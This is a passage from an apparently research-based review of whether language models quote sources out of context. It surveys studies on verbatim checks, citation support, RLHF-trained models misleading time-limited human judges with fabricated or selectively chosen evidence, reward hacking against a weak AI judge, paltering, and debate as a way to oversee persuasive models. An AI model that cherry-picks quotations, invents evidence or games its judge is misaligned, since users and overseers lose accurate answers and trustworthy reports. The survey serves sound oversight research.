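Other studies so far have either checked quotations or read the sources, but *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) did some of both with the same articles. Its subject was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a human review of the 102 articles that use the term, which classified 84 as mentioning the plume only in passing and 18 as discussing it in substance.

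Three tools each received all 102 articles and had to fill in a database with one row per article. Two were coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The third was Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads. Each row included the role the term played in the article, a supporting quotation and its page number. A separate program then searched for each quotation in the article it was attributed to.

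| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Word for word in the article | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Passing mentions classified as substantial (of 84) | 66 | 34 | 65 |
| Substantial articles classified correctly (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Codex made no errors on the verbatim check, but it misclassified 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial discussions, and its agreement with the human review was little better than chance. It classified all 18 substantial articles correctly, but this means little because a tool that called every article substantial would do the same. Claude Code did better but still misclassified 40% of the passing mentions.

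An article about a hailstorm might mention once that forecasters call the weather pattern behind it a Spanish plume. A tool can copy that remark exactly and then list the article in a database as a study of Spanish plumes. The tool has exaggerated how much the article covers Spanish plumes, but this isn't a contextomy, because the quotation is genuine and means what it appears to mean. Someone who read only the database would think there was several times as much research on Spanish plumes as there is.

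Al Kalbani and colleagues did not compare each quotation with the classification next to it, so these misclassifications cannot be taken as a count of misleading quotations. Some of the quotations may have shown plainly that the mention was only passing. The line between a passing mention and a substantial one is also partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers treated every departure from the earlier review as an error. The experiment does show that a tool can copy text from a hundred articles without error and still misjudge how most of those articles use it.

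In a further task, the tools wrote syntheses of the literature, and Schultz compared quotations in them with the articles without knowing which tool had written which. Codex quoted nothing, while Claude Code quoted a lot. Schultz checked only the quotations in the first two of Claude Code's ten themes, and all of them were accurate. He had written the earlier review, so he was well placed to notice a quotation that misrepresented an article. But the published result is about wording and attribution, so it would be a stretch to say that he checked the context and found no misleading quotations.

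NotebookLM used only two quotations, and both had errors. One had the wrong page number. The other was attributed to an article by Fery and Faranda, but the sentence isn't in the article and appears word for word in a referee's comment on the manuscript. Attributing a critic's words to the people being criticized can mislead readers badly, but this is misattribution, which a verbatim check against the article catches.

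### Citations of the wrong paper or passage

Some studies measure faults less closely related to quoting out of context, but people may cite them as evidence about it. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), three models used search tools to answer unresolved biomedical research questions. Their answers cited papers and clinical trials 4,863 times, and only about 35 of these citations (0.7%) were invented.

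Jeong then checked whether the real citations supported the claims attached to them, using a model to compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited work. The model classified 15.9% of 4,649 citations as not supporting their claims. With a second model, from a different company, the share was 10.6%. One answer gave a vaccine's effectiveness as about 91% and cited an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the identification number it gave belonged to the ophthalmology paper.

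There were no quotations to check here, and the fault is almost the opposite of quoting out of context, because a reader who follows the link to the ophthalmology paper will see the problem at once, while someone who checks an out-of-context quotation finds the expected words and may stop there. The estimate is also uncertain, since a non-expert who checked a sample by hand flagged fewer citations than the models had, and agreement with the models was modest.

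Jeong's judge was given an abstract, so it could flag a quotation that made a paper seem to conclude the opposite. It would probably miss a caveat that appears only in the methods section. Jeong repeated the test with the full text for 149 citations, and 16.1% failed. The similar rate suggests that abstracts are enough to find papers on the wrong topic, but it doesn't show that they are enough to find a missing caveat.

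*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, quote the right passage. In one condition, a program forced every quotation to be verbatim, much as in GopherCite.

For one set of biomedical questions, annotators had marked the passages that contain the evidence. The researchers scored how much the models' quotations overlapped with these passages, on a scale from 0 to 100. The constraint, which guarantees exact wording, raised Qwen's score from 6 to 17 but lowered Gemma's from 29 to 21. Even with exact wording, both models' quotations overlapped little with the marked passages.

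A low overlap doesn't make a quotation misleading, because another sentence may support the claim just as well. But Yeginbergen and colleagues also found a pattern that could lead to one-sided evidence. Each of these questions came with about five relevant documents, and 81.8% of the citations were to the first two. If the fifth document contained the most important objection, the answer would be unlikely to quote it simply because of the order of the documents, even if nobody intended to leave it out.

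### How the studies compare

The closest thing to a count of how often copied words mislead comes from an older study of extractive summaries by Zhang, Wan and Bansal. Each kind of misleading cut appeared in under 5% of the summaries, although nobody meant to deceive. These figures don't apply to quotations in answers. A summary may join several fragments, which gives it more chances to mislead than a single continuous quotation. The summarization systems also weren't choosing sentences to support a claim, and doing so might make misleading choices more likely.

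| Study | What the researchers counted | Checks | Bearing on contextomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7,049 claims with verbatim quotations | Verbatim and support | Shows how many quotations pass both checks; no information on how many would fail a context check |
| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 cited passages, mostly without regard to quotation | Fidelity to the whole page | Could reveal dropped qualifiers and reversals, but the 30.6% leaves them out |
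| Al Kalbani and colleagues | 302 quotations, and the classification of 102 articles by each tool | Verbatim; separately, the role of a term in the article | Shows that exact copying and misreading can occur together |
| Jeong | 4,649 citations of real papers and trials | Support, from title and abstract | Almost none; counts claims attached to works that don't support them |
| Yeginbergen and colleagues | Quotations from two small models | Verbatim in one condition; overlap with marked evidence | Shows that exact quotations often come from other passages than the marked ones |
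| Zhang, Wan and Bansal | 1,600 extractive summaries | Human search for misleading text | Counts misleading cuts, but not in answers to questions |

These figures can't be combined, for example by multiplying the share of verbatim quotations in one study by the share of distorted passages in another, because the studies used different models, documents and tasks. Misquotation and distortion also may not be independent, since forcing a model to quote could change how often it distorts.

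### An experiment that would give a rate

The missing number is a conditional one. Among quotations that pass the verbatim and support checks, what share fails the context check?

$$
\text{rate} = \frac{\text{number that pass the first two checks and fail the third}}{\text{number that pass the first two checks}}
$$

The denominator leaves out quotations that a judge could reject without reading the source, since those are a different problem and easier to solve. Researchers should count contextomies and selective evidence as separate kinds of failure.

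Researchers could run the experiment by giving several models long documents and ordinary questions, and asking for answers with verbatim quotations. A program would discard quotations that don't match the documents. One group of readers would see only the claim and the quotation, as a typical judge does, and mark the pairs they accept. A second group would read the accepted quotations in context. Separate groups are better because someone who has just accepted a quotation may be reluctant to change their mind. At least two people should read each case in context, and the results should include how often they disagree, as readers did over Dick Cheney's remark about nuclear weapons.

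The choice of documents matters as much as the choice of readers. Guidelines alone would probably give too low a rate, for the reason already mentioned. Court judgments, book reviews and scientific papers with long discussions of their limitations would be a harder test, but researchers who used only such documents would learn little about everyday use. They would need a sample of the documents that people really ask about, with results for the harder ones reported separately. It would also help to have people answer some of the same questions with quotations. A 2% rate of misleading quotation by models would be a different kind of problem if the rate for careful people were 3% than if it were 0.1%.

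Measuring how often a rare fault occurs requires a large sample. If readers found no misleading quotations in a sample of 300, the true rate could still be about 1%, because with no cases in *n* trials the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*. They would need about 1,500 quotations from each model to estimate a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point, and more if many of the quotations came from the same few documents, since errors in quoting the same document tend to occur together.

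Finding contextomies takes less work than finding selective evidence, because the reader usually needs only the sentences around the quotation. To find selective evidence, someone has to read the whole document 1,500 times, or at least once for every question about it. Using documents of ten or twenty pages would keep the work manageable, but it would exclude the 400-page contracts for which people most need help.

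A second experiment could test whether context affects models' answers. Researchers would write two versions of a document, such as the invented trial report with and without its second sentence, about the later admissions and the deaths. A model that makes the same claim with the same quotation in both cases has failed to account for the sentence that should have changed its answer. The experiment would show how often a model makes this mistake when a document contains such a sentence, but not how often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers decide how many documents contain one. It would need far fewer readers, since the researchers know in advance which quotations are misleading.

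Some of this work could use data that is already public. Seo and colleagues have released their dataset, including the answers and the content of the cited pages. A program could find the cited passages whose quoted words appear on the page and pass them to human readers, starting with those at levels 3 and 4. Zhang and colleagues have released their questions and code, so others could generate new clinical answers and compare the fully supported quotations with the guideline text.

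## Does rewarding models for convincing a judge produce selective quotation?

Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's approval, using a reward model as DeepMind did for GopherCite. There is a simple argument that this training will teach a model to quote selectively if whoever gives the reward sees only the quotations. Experiments support several steps of the argument, but nobody seems to have tested the whole argument.

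### The argument from incentives

Suppose a model answers a question with a claim *c* and a quotation *q*, and the judge gives it a reward *R*(*c*, *q*) that doesn't depend on the rest of the source. If the sentence after the quotation reverses its meaning, the reward is the same as if that sentence didn't exist, so training can't discourage the model from leaving it out.

Rewarding a model for convincing a judge can encourage it to leave out context when its answer is wrong. Suppose a program blocks invented quotations, as the constrained sampling of Menick and colleagues did, and the judge rejects any claim that goes beyond its quotation. The model can then win approval for a wrong answer only by quoting genuine words that seem to support it. Whether the quotation is a contextomy or selective evidence, it earns a reward, so training makes the model more likely to produce others like it.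 This can happen even if the model doesn't know its answer is wrong and has no intention to deceive.

But rewarding a model for convincing a judge also encourages accuracy, because the right answer usually has better evidence in the source. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the most persuasive quotation available favours the right answer or a wrong one.

### A small calculation

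Imagine a report of 200 sentences and a question with one right and one wrong answer. Five of the sentences are ambiguous, and a judge who reads one of them alone accepts the wrong answer 60% of the time. Any other sentence persuades the judge of the wrong answer only 5% of the time. A selector that has to defend the wrong answer draws *N* sentences at random (possibly the same one twice) and keeps the most persuasive. The probability that the judge accepts the wrong answer is

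$$
P = 0.05 + 0.55\,(1 - 0.975^N)
$$

where the part in brackets is the chance of drawing at least one ambiguous sentence.

| Sentences drawn (*N*) | Chance of finding an ambiguous one | Judge accepts the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| 16 | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 49.1% |

Every quotation in the table would pass a verbatim check, yet the judge is wrong almost eight times as often with 64 draws as with one.

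Now suppose that the selector also chooses its answer, and that ten other sentences support the right answer so clearly that each convinces the judge 90% of the time. With 64 draws, the selector finds at least one of these ten 96% of the time and gives the right answer. It defends the wrong answer with an ambiguous sentence only 3% of the time.

The result reverses if the right answer is clear only from several passages read together, so that no single sentence convinces the judge of it more than half the time. The selector then picks an ambiguous sentence whenever it finds one, and gives the wrong answer 80% of the time.

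### Sentences chosen for an assigned answer

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built selectors much like this one. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, an *evidence agent* picked sentences from a passage to make a judge favour that answer. The judge, also a model, saw the question, the options and the chosen sentences, but not the rest of the passage. Some agents tested every sentence on the judge, while others learned to predict how much each sentence would sway it. The agents could only copy whole sentences, so they couldn't invent evidence.

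The questions came from two sets of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages and four options per question, and DREAM has dialogues and three options. Teachers had deliberately made the wrong options plausible. For 100 questions from each set, the researchers showed people one chosen sentence instead of the passage or dialogue, and recorded how often they picked the answer it was meant to support.

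| Sentence shown | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Chosen by people | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Chosen by the best trained agent on RACE | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |
| Chosen by the best searching agent | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |

On RACE, showing readers one sentence that the trained agent had quoted from the passage roughly doubled how often they picked the wrong answer it defended, from 15.8% to 31.1%. But readers picked the agent's answer more than twice as often when it was right. People who selected sentences for the same purpose did about as well as the agent, so misleading readers took no special skill when the passages already contained sentences that could mislead.

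In one DREAM dialogue, a man speculates about the next fifty years, including spirits moved into new bodies and computers that recognise feelings. The possible answers to what the speakers are talking about are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future. The last is correct, but for each option an agent found a sentence that made the judge over 99% confident that it was correct.

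Not every text contains quotations that could support a wrong answer. In preliminary tests on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short extracts from a passage, the agents could convince the judge only of the correct answer. If a passage contains a single date, no sentence in it supports a different one. Selective quotation is probably a bigger danger for questions about a document's overall meaning than for looking up a fact.

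The agents could not choose which answer to defend, so an agent defending a wrong answer wasn't choosing to deceive, and the 31.1% figure doesn't estimate how often a model would mislead readers if it could answer freely. But the incentive argument doesn't depend on a deceptive motive. It depends on whether searching for whatever persuades an uninformed judge turns up genuine sentences that mislead people. The agents' search did, although they had only ever tried to persuade models.

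Perez and colleagues also had the agents for all the options compete, so that readers saw a sentence for each option. With the best selection method, readers answered 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly from about a fifth of the text, compared with 82.3% from the full passage. Sentences chosen only for their similarity to the question gave 69.7%, so most of the benefit of debate may have come from seeing relevant sentences, whoever picked them.

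### The worry about WebGPT

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) saw the same danger in WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they were training at OpenAI. It searched the web, collected extracts from pages and then wrote an answer. It could quote only words that appeared on the current page. People compared pairs of answers and judged their accuracy by how well the extracts supported them, rather than by doing their own research. The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons.

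The best version of the system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This matches the selector in the calculation with *N* = 64, except that it chose among whole answers, which could reach different conclusions. People preferred the selected answers to unselected ones 68% of the time. The selected answers may have had better research, more persuasive extracts, or both, and we can't tell which from the preferences alone.

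Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even if these don't reflect the evidence fairly. They expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions, and suggest debate as a remedy.

Nakano and colleagues also report "early signs" of cherry-picking, in that WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions built into questions. This is weak evidence that the reward led to selective quotation, because GPT-3 could have had the same tendency before anyone rewarded it for persuasive references, and a model can accept a false assumption without quoting anything unfairly. In one example, which they present as a case of relying on unreliable sources, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. A web page that promotes wishing may well contain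 exactly that claim, in which case the quotation is fair and the mistake was to trust the page.

What a selector learns to quote also depends on what its judge finds convincing. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a question with two conflicting paragraphs and recorded which paragraph their answers followed. According to *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded language models are, relevance to the topic mattered most in that test. *MillStone* also cites a finding that rewriting a text to include statistics and quotations substantially raises its rank in model-powered search. A judge with these preferences would reward an on-topic quotation whether or not a caveat followed it in the source.

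### Did RLHF teach a model to mislead readers?

The most cited evidence that rewarding models for convincing a judge can produce selective quotation is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the reading-comprehension half of the study, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, had to choose between two answers to a question about a text of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Then 35 experienced readers judged answers from before and after the training. They could consult the text but had only three minutes per answer.

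| | Task-specific reward: before | after | General reward: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that readers accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Readers approved of more answers after the training, but the model was hardly more accurate. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded it for correct answers, its wrong answers misled readers far less often.

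These effects are large, but they aren't a measure of selective quotation, because the model could also invent its evidence. Wen and colleagues report that it did so before and after training, and that readers found the inventions more convincing after training. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model gave what the researchers describe as fabricated statistics, and a reader commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

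Wen and colleagues also give an example of selection. One question asks whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The model wrongly chose the aliens both before and after training, and both times picked out fragments of the story as evidence. A reader objected that the first set didn't support the answer, but a reader of the second set wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". This is what the incentive argument predicts, but it is a single case. Wen and colleagues don't count how many misleading arguments relied on selected text, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from selection, invention or better reasoning in the written arguments.

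A more serious problem is that the reward models were never given the texts that the questions were about. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this in the experiment's code and reported it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each text. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

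They then reran the experiment, giving the full texts to both the trained model and the reward model. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting its judge's errors while its real performance falls. But they tested only this one setting and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only whether the original experiment shows that ordinary training leads models to do so.

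The two faults have different consequences for selective quotation. The incentive argument depends on the judge being unable to see the text, and Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately. But a model that has read only the first tenth of a text can't select from the rest, so it will often have to invent a suitable quotation. Chandna and colleagues repaired both faults together. Neither experiment therefore tests the case that matters here, in which the model reads the whole text and the judge sees only verified quotations.

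### Other training experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a consultant, an adviser who argues alone before a judge, and uses the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before the consultant was trained on the judge's preferences and 50% afterwards. These figures measure persuasion in general, so they don't show how often the judge accepted a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the judge was too sceptical at first because it had learned from consultations given by people and by a different model. The consultant became more repetitive with training, and most of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first, so it doesn't seem to have learned to select quotations more cleverly.

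*Machine Bullshit* (2025) has more direct evidence about selective truth, though not about quotations. It examines four techniques: *paltering* (misleading people with true but selective statements), empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much worse people's decisions were after an AI assistant in a marketplace had used each technique. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after it, on the study's scale of benefit to the user. Unverified claims were associated with about the same loss as paltering before RLHF, but afterwards the loss was clearly largest for paltering. The regression can't establish that paltering itself caused the bad decisions, but the change is in the direction the incentive argument predicts.

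*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of training against a weak judge, though the test involves no quotations. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model gives the reward instead of people.) The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout the experiment. It decided whether each final answer was right, without access to the correct answers.

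When the model worked alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody had truncated the problems, so reward hacking can occur without the faults that Chandna and colleagues found. The comparison with quotation is loose because this judge could read the whole written solution and lacked only the skill to find the error, whereas a judge of quotations lacks the text that would reveal it.

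In a second version, the same model also played a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong and earning whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge stayed about as reliable as before. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it worked alone and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more in practice because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

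The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues concede that they can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle point. To answer a contextomy, a critic may need to supply only the missing sentence, which would easily fit. Selective evidence from a 400-page contract could be harder to answer in 150 words if the clauses that outweigh the quotation are long or far apart.

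## Does an opposing debater expose misleading quotations?

Debate could help because an opponent who has read the source can quote what a misleading quotation leaves out, as Menick and colleagues suggested for GopherCite. The judge then doesn't have to find the missing part.

The prospect of exposure may also change what debaters quote in the first place. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, trace this idea to Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who argued in 2018 that debate encourages AI systems to be honest as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Refuting a misleading quotation means producing the context it lacks, and for that four things have to go right:

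- the correcting context exists as a passage that someone can quote
- the passage fits within the debate's word limit
- the opponent finds it
- the judge gives it the right weight

A debate can fail even if each of these four steps is likely to succeed. If each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the opponent corrects 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of misleading quotations. At 70% each, the figure falls to 24%.

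The opponent's silence is also informative. Suppose that a share *m* of quotations mislead, that an opponent answers a misleading one with the missing passage with probability *s*, and that opponents never object to fair quotations. If the opponent says nothing, the probability that the quotation misleads is

$$
P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s) + (1-m)}
$$

If *m* is 20% and existence, length and search each have a 90% chance, an opponent's silence lowers the probability that the quotation is misleading to 6%. With a 70% chance for each, silence lowers it only to 14%. In a consultancy nobody can object, so *s* is zero and the probability stays at 20%. How much a judge should trust an unchallenged quotation therefore depends on how good the opponent is at searching.

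### Debates about stories the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate with verified quotations on both human and model judges. Like Wen and colleagues, they took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts were science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges had probably not read them. For each question, the researchers kept only the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting.

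In a debate, two copies of a model read the story and defended one answer each. Over three rounds, each wrote one argument of up to 150 words per round without seeing the other's argument for that round, so they could respond to each other only from the second round. A consultant wrote up to 300 words per round, to keep the total length the same, and defended the right answer half the time.

A program checked every passage that a debater marked as a quotation. It ignored punctuation and capitalization, and labelled the quotation verified if the words matched a continuous stretch of the story. The judges were to trust only verified quotations. This check is stricter about ellipses than that of Zhang and colleagues, since a quotation that skips words won't normally match. But because it ignores question marks, a debater could present a character's question ("You trust him?") as a statement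 and the quotation would still be verified.

| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from earlier readers of QuALITY's hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expect that people would do at least as well on the questions they selected. Debate brought people close to the accuracy of readers who had the story. Human judges were also fairly good at knowing when to trust their own verdicts. They were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of the debates they judged without asking questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy.

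To test how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies in which the advisers gave only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. They attribute the low accuracy with arguments alone to lying being easier without quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side defending the wrong answer.

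This held in consultancies too, where no opponent could supply missing context. For these stories, genuine quotations picked to defend a wrong answer misled the judge less than the arguments around them did. One likely reason is that the judge is freer to interpret a quotation when no argument comes with it to explain what it supposedly means. The comparison used a single model as judge, and people may respond differently. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, although the quotations they saw always came with arguments.

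### What happens when the advisers become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive without training them. A model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Having a critic suggest improvements worked less well than writing more versions.

Greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate in consultancies, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. It made the judge more accurate in debates, because the side with the right answer gained more. In the last section's example of imaginary selectors, a long search was even more likely to find a clear sentence for the right answer than an ambiguous one for the wrong answer, which suggests how the side with the right answer could gain more.

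The pattern held with three different model judges. People in Khan and colleagues' study were also less accurate when the debaters were weaker models than when they were GPT-4-Turbo, though the questions were different. The weaker models argued less well and invented more quotations, while the stronger debaters used longer, verified ones. Some of the gain from stronger debaters may therefore have come from quoting accurately. If so, stronger debaters would help less in a debate where every quotation is verified from the start.

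The result may also depend on the models. They had all gone through RLHF, which Khan and colleagues think makes them more likely to be honest, and they sometimes gave up when told to defend a wrong answer. It isn't clear that debate would work as well with a model that had learned to deceive.

### The Cuban arms sale

Michael and colleagues ran a similar experiment with human debaters and judges. Most of the debaters were from New York University's debate team. The judges gave a probability for each answer after every round and could end the session at any time. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of highlighted, verbatim quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much.

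Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although they saw more of the story in consultancies (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5% in debates). Consultants who defended the wrong answer still deceived judges 40% of the time, so seeing more genuine quotations did not protect the judges. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need less evidence because a claim gains credibility when an opponent fails to refute it, which is the inference from silence described above.

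One question from this experiment shows how an opponent can expose a misleading quotation. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in *The Cool War*, sells ammunition to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, not that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans, which is the wrong answer offered.

The consultant had to defend the wrong answer and had an excellent quotation for it. Over about a dozen turns, it kept quoting Pashkov's line to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge was suspicious and asked what evidence a dishonest adviser might use for the other answer. The consultant admitted that the police arrest the Cubans and find the arms, and quoted the start of that passage, but ran out of space before the Cubans' claim, two lines later, that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge never saw that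 claim and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence might be hidden.

In the debate, one side used the same quotation about a disturbance. The opponent replied with the Cubans' claim, a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat, and a passage in which he leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car for the police to find. The judge put the probability of the right answer at 30% after the opening statements, 60% after the next round, and 99% after the round that included the invoice.

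The line about a disturbance is selective evidence rather than a contextomy. Pashkov does say it to his customers, and the evidence that outweighs it comes thousands of words later, so reading the neighbouring sentences would not have helped the judge. The truncated report of the arrest is closer to a contextomy, because the next exchange changes what the arrest suggests. In this case, the opponent addressed both.

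Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the difference between the two procedures, so we can't tell from them how often an opponent succeeds. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the same question, both quoted the line about a disturbance and argued over its meaning. One eventually quoted the passage about the invoice, and the other then quoted it too, as further evidence of trouble for the Americans. After four rounds, the judge still considered the answers equally likely.

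With GPT-4, debate worked no better than consultancy overall. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues later found a clear benefit from debate with GPT-4-Turbo, but the GPT-4 result shows that an opponent with full access to the source may still contribute little from it.

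### Why debates go wrong

Both groups of researchers read the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer and labelled what had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues had 161 such sessions out of 953. Their judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, or roughly 100 and 60 sessions. Michael and colleagues had only about 25 of each type. A session could receive several labels, so the columns below don't add up to 100%, and the table leaves out some rarer labels.

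| Contribution to a wrong verdict | Khan: debates | Khan: consultancies | Michael: debates | Michael: consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | – | 74% | – | 52% |
| The side with the right answer used the evidence poorly | 67% | 13% | 46% | 20% |
| That side failed to answer its opponent | 26% | – | 21% | 0% |
| The right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% | – | – |
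| The right answer was only implicit | 14% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Judge overlooked or misread something | 25% | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| Judge stopped after one round | – | – | 25% | 8% |

*A dash means that the label did not apply or that the researchers did not use it.*

Khan and colleagues describe consultants who quoted passages that plausibly supported the wrong answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. This is the most common fault in consultancies, and an opponent is supposed to prevent it. Judges asked for contrary evidence and usually didn't get it, and they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding something or there was nothing to find. Multiplying 74% by 22% gives 16% of all consultancies, or about a third of those in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer. Some of these may have involved quotations taken out of context, but the category also includes selective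 evidence and consultants who said nothing about a damaging passage.

When there is an opposing debater, the opponent has to find the evidence instead of the judge, and may miss it too. In two thirds of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a sentence from the story that plainly proved it right or its opponent wrong. Other debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds. These cases make up only about 8% of all debates, but the stories were short and the debating model had the full text.

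Sometimes the opponent had no such sentence to find. In 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates, Khan and colleagues judged the right answer hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference from the text. A character's motives may be obvious to someone who has read the whole story even if no single passage states them. The opponent can then describe the overall pattern, but the judge has to trust that description, while the other side has a verified quotation.

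Judges could also go wrong with the right passage on the screen. Inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates and 38% in Michael and colleagues'. In the debate about the Cubans, the judge at first leaned towards the wrong answer, partly because they mistakenly believed the other side hadn't mentioned any arms. That debater complained, and the judge apologised and changed the probabilities. If the judge had stopped one round earlier, the verdict would have been wrong.

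In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the opening statements. The two sides wrote these without seeing each other's, so neither had yet had a chance to respond to the other's quotations. The scoring gave judges some reason to stop early. A judge who gave the right answer a probability *p* and continued for *t* extra rounds scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. Going from 90% to 99% confidence in the right answer adds about 0.14 points, which is more than the penalty for two extra rounds but less than the penalty for three. The researchers had expected the penalty to be too small to discourage judges from continuing, and suspect that the time and effort of judging another round also discouraged them.

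Neither group used a label for passages too long to quote. Michael and colleagues' two debaters together quoted an average of 362 characters per round, out of the 500 available to them, which suggests that the limit rarely restricted them. But they were quoting from short stories, where a sentence or two is often enough. An opponent may need far more space to show that a report's conclusion doesn't follow from its tables.

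These labels cover only wrong verdicts, so they can't show how many misleading quotations the opponents exposed. If an opponent missed one and the judge still chose the right answer, the case doesn't appear in the table. The debater arguing for the right answer can also quote misleadingly. At least one of Michael and colleagues' "honest" debaters lied because it seemed likely to help. Judges could therefore have chosen the right answer 88% of the time even if many misleading quotations from both sides went uncorrected.

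The transcripts could allow a more direct count of how often opponents expose misleading quotations. Readers who know the stories could mark which verified quotations mislead, then check whether the opponent's next speech included the missing passage. Michael and colleagues have released their debates, and their judges recorded a probability after every round, so researchers could also measure how much each correction changed the judge's mind.

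### Does the opponent correct the quotation or just outweigh it?

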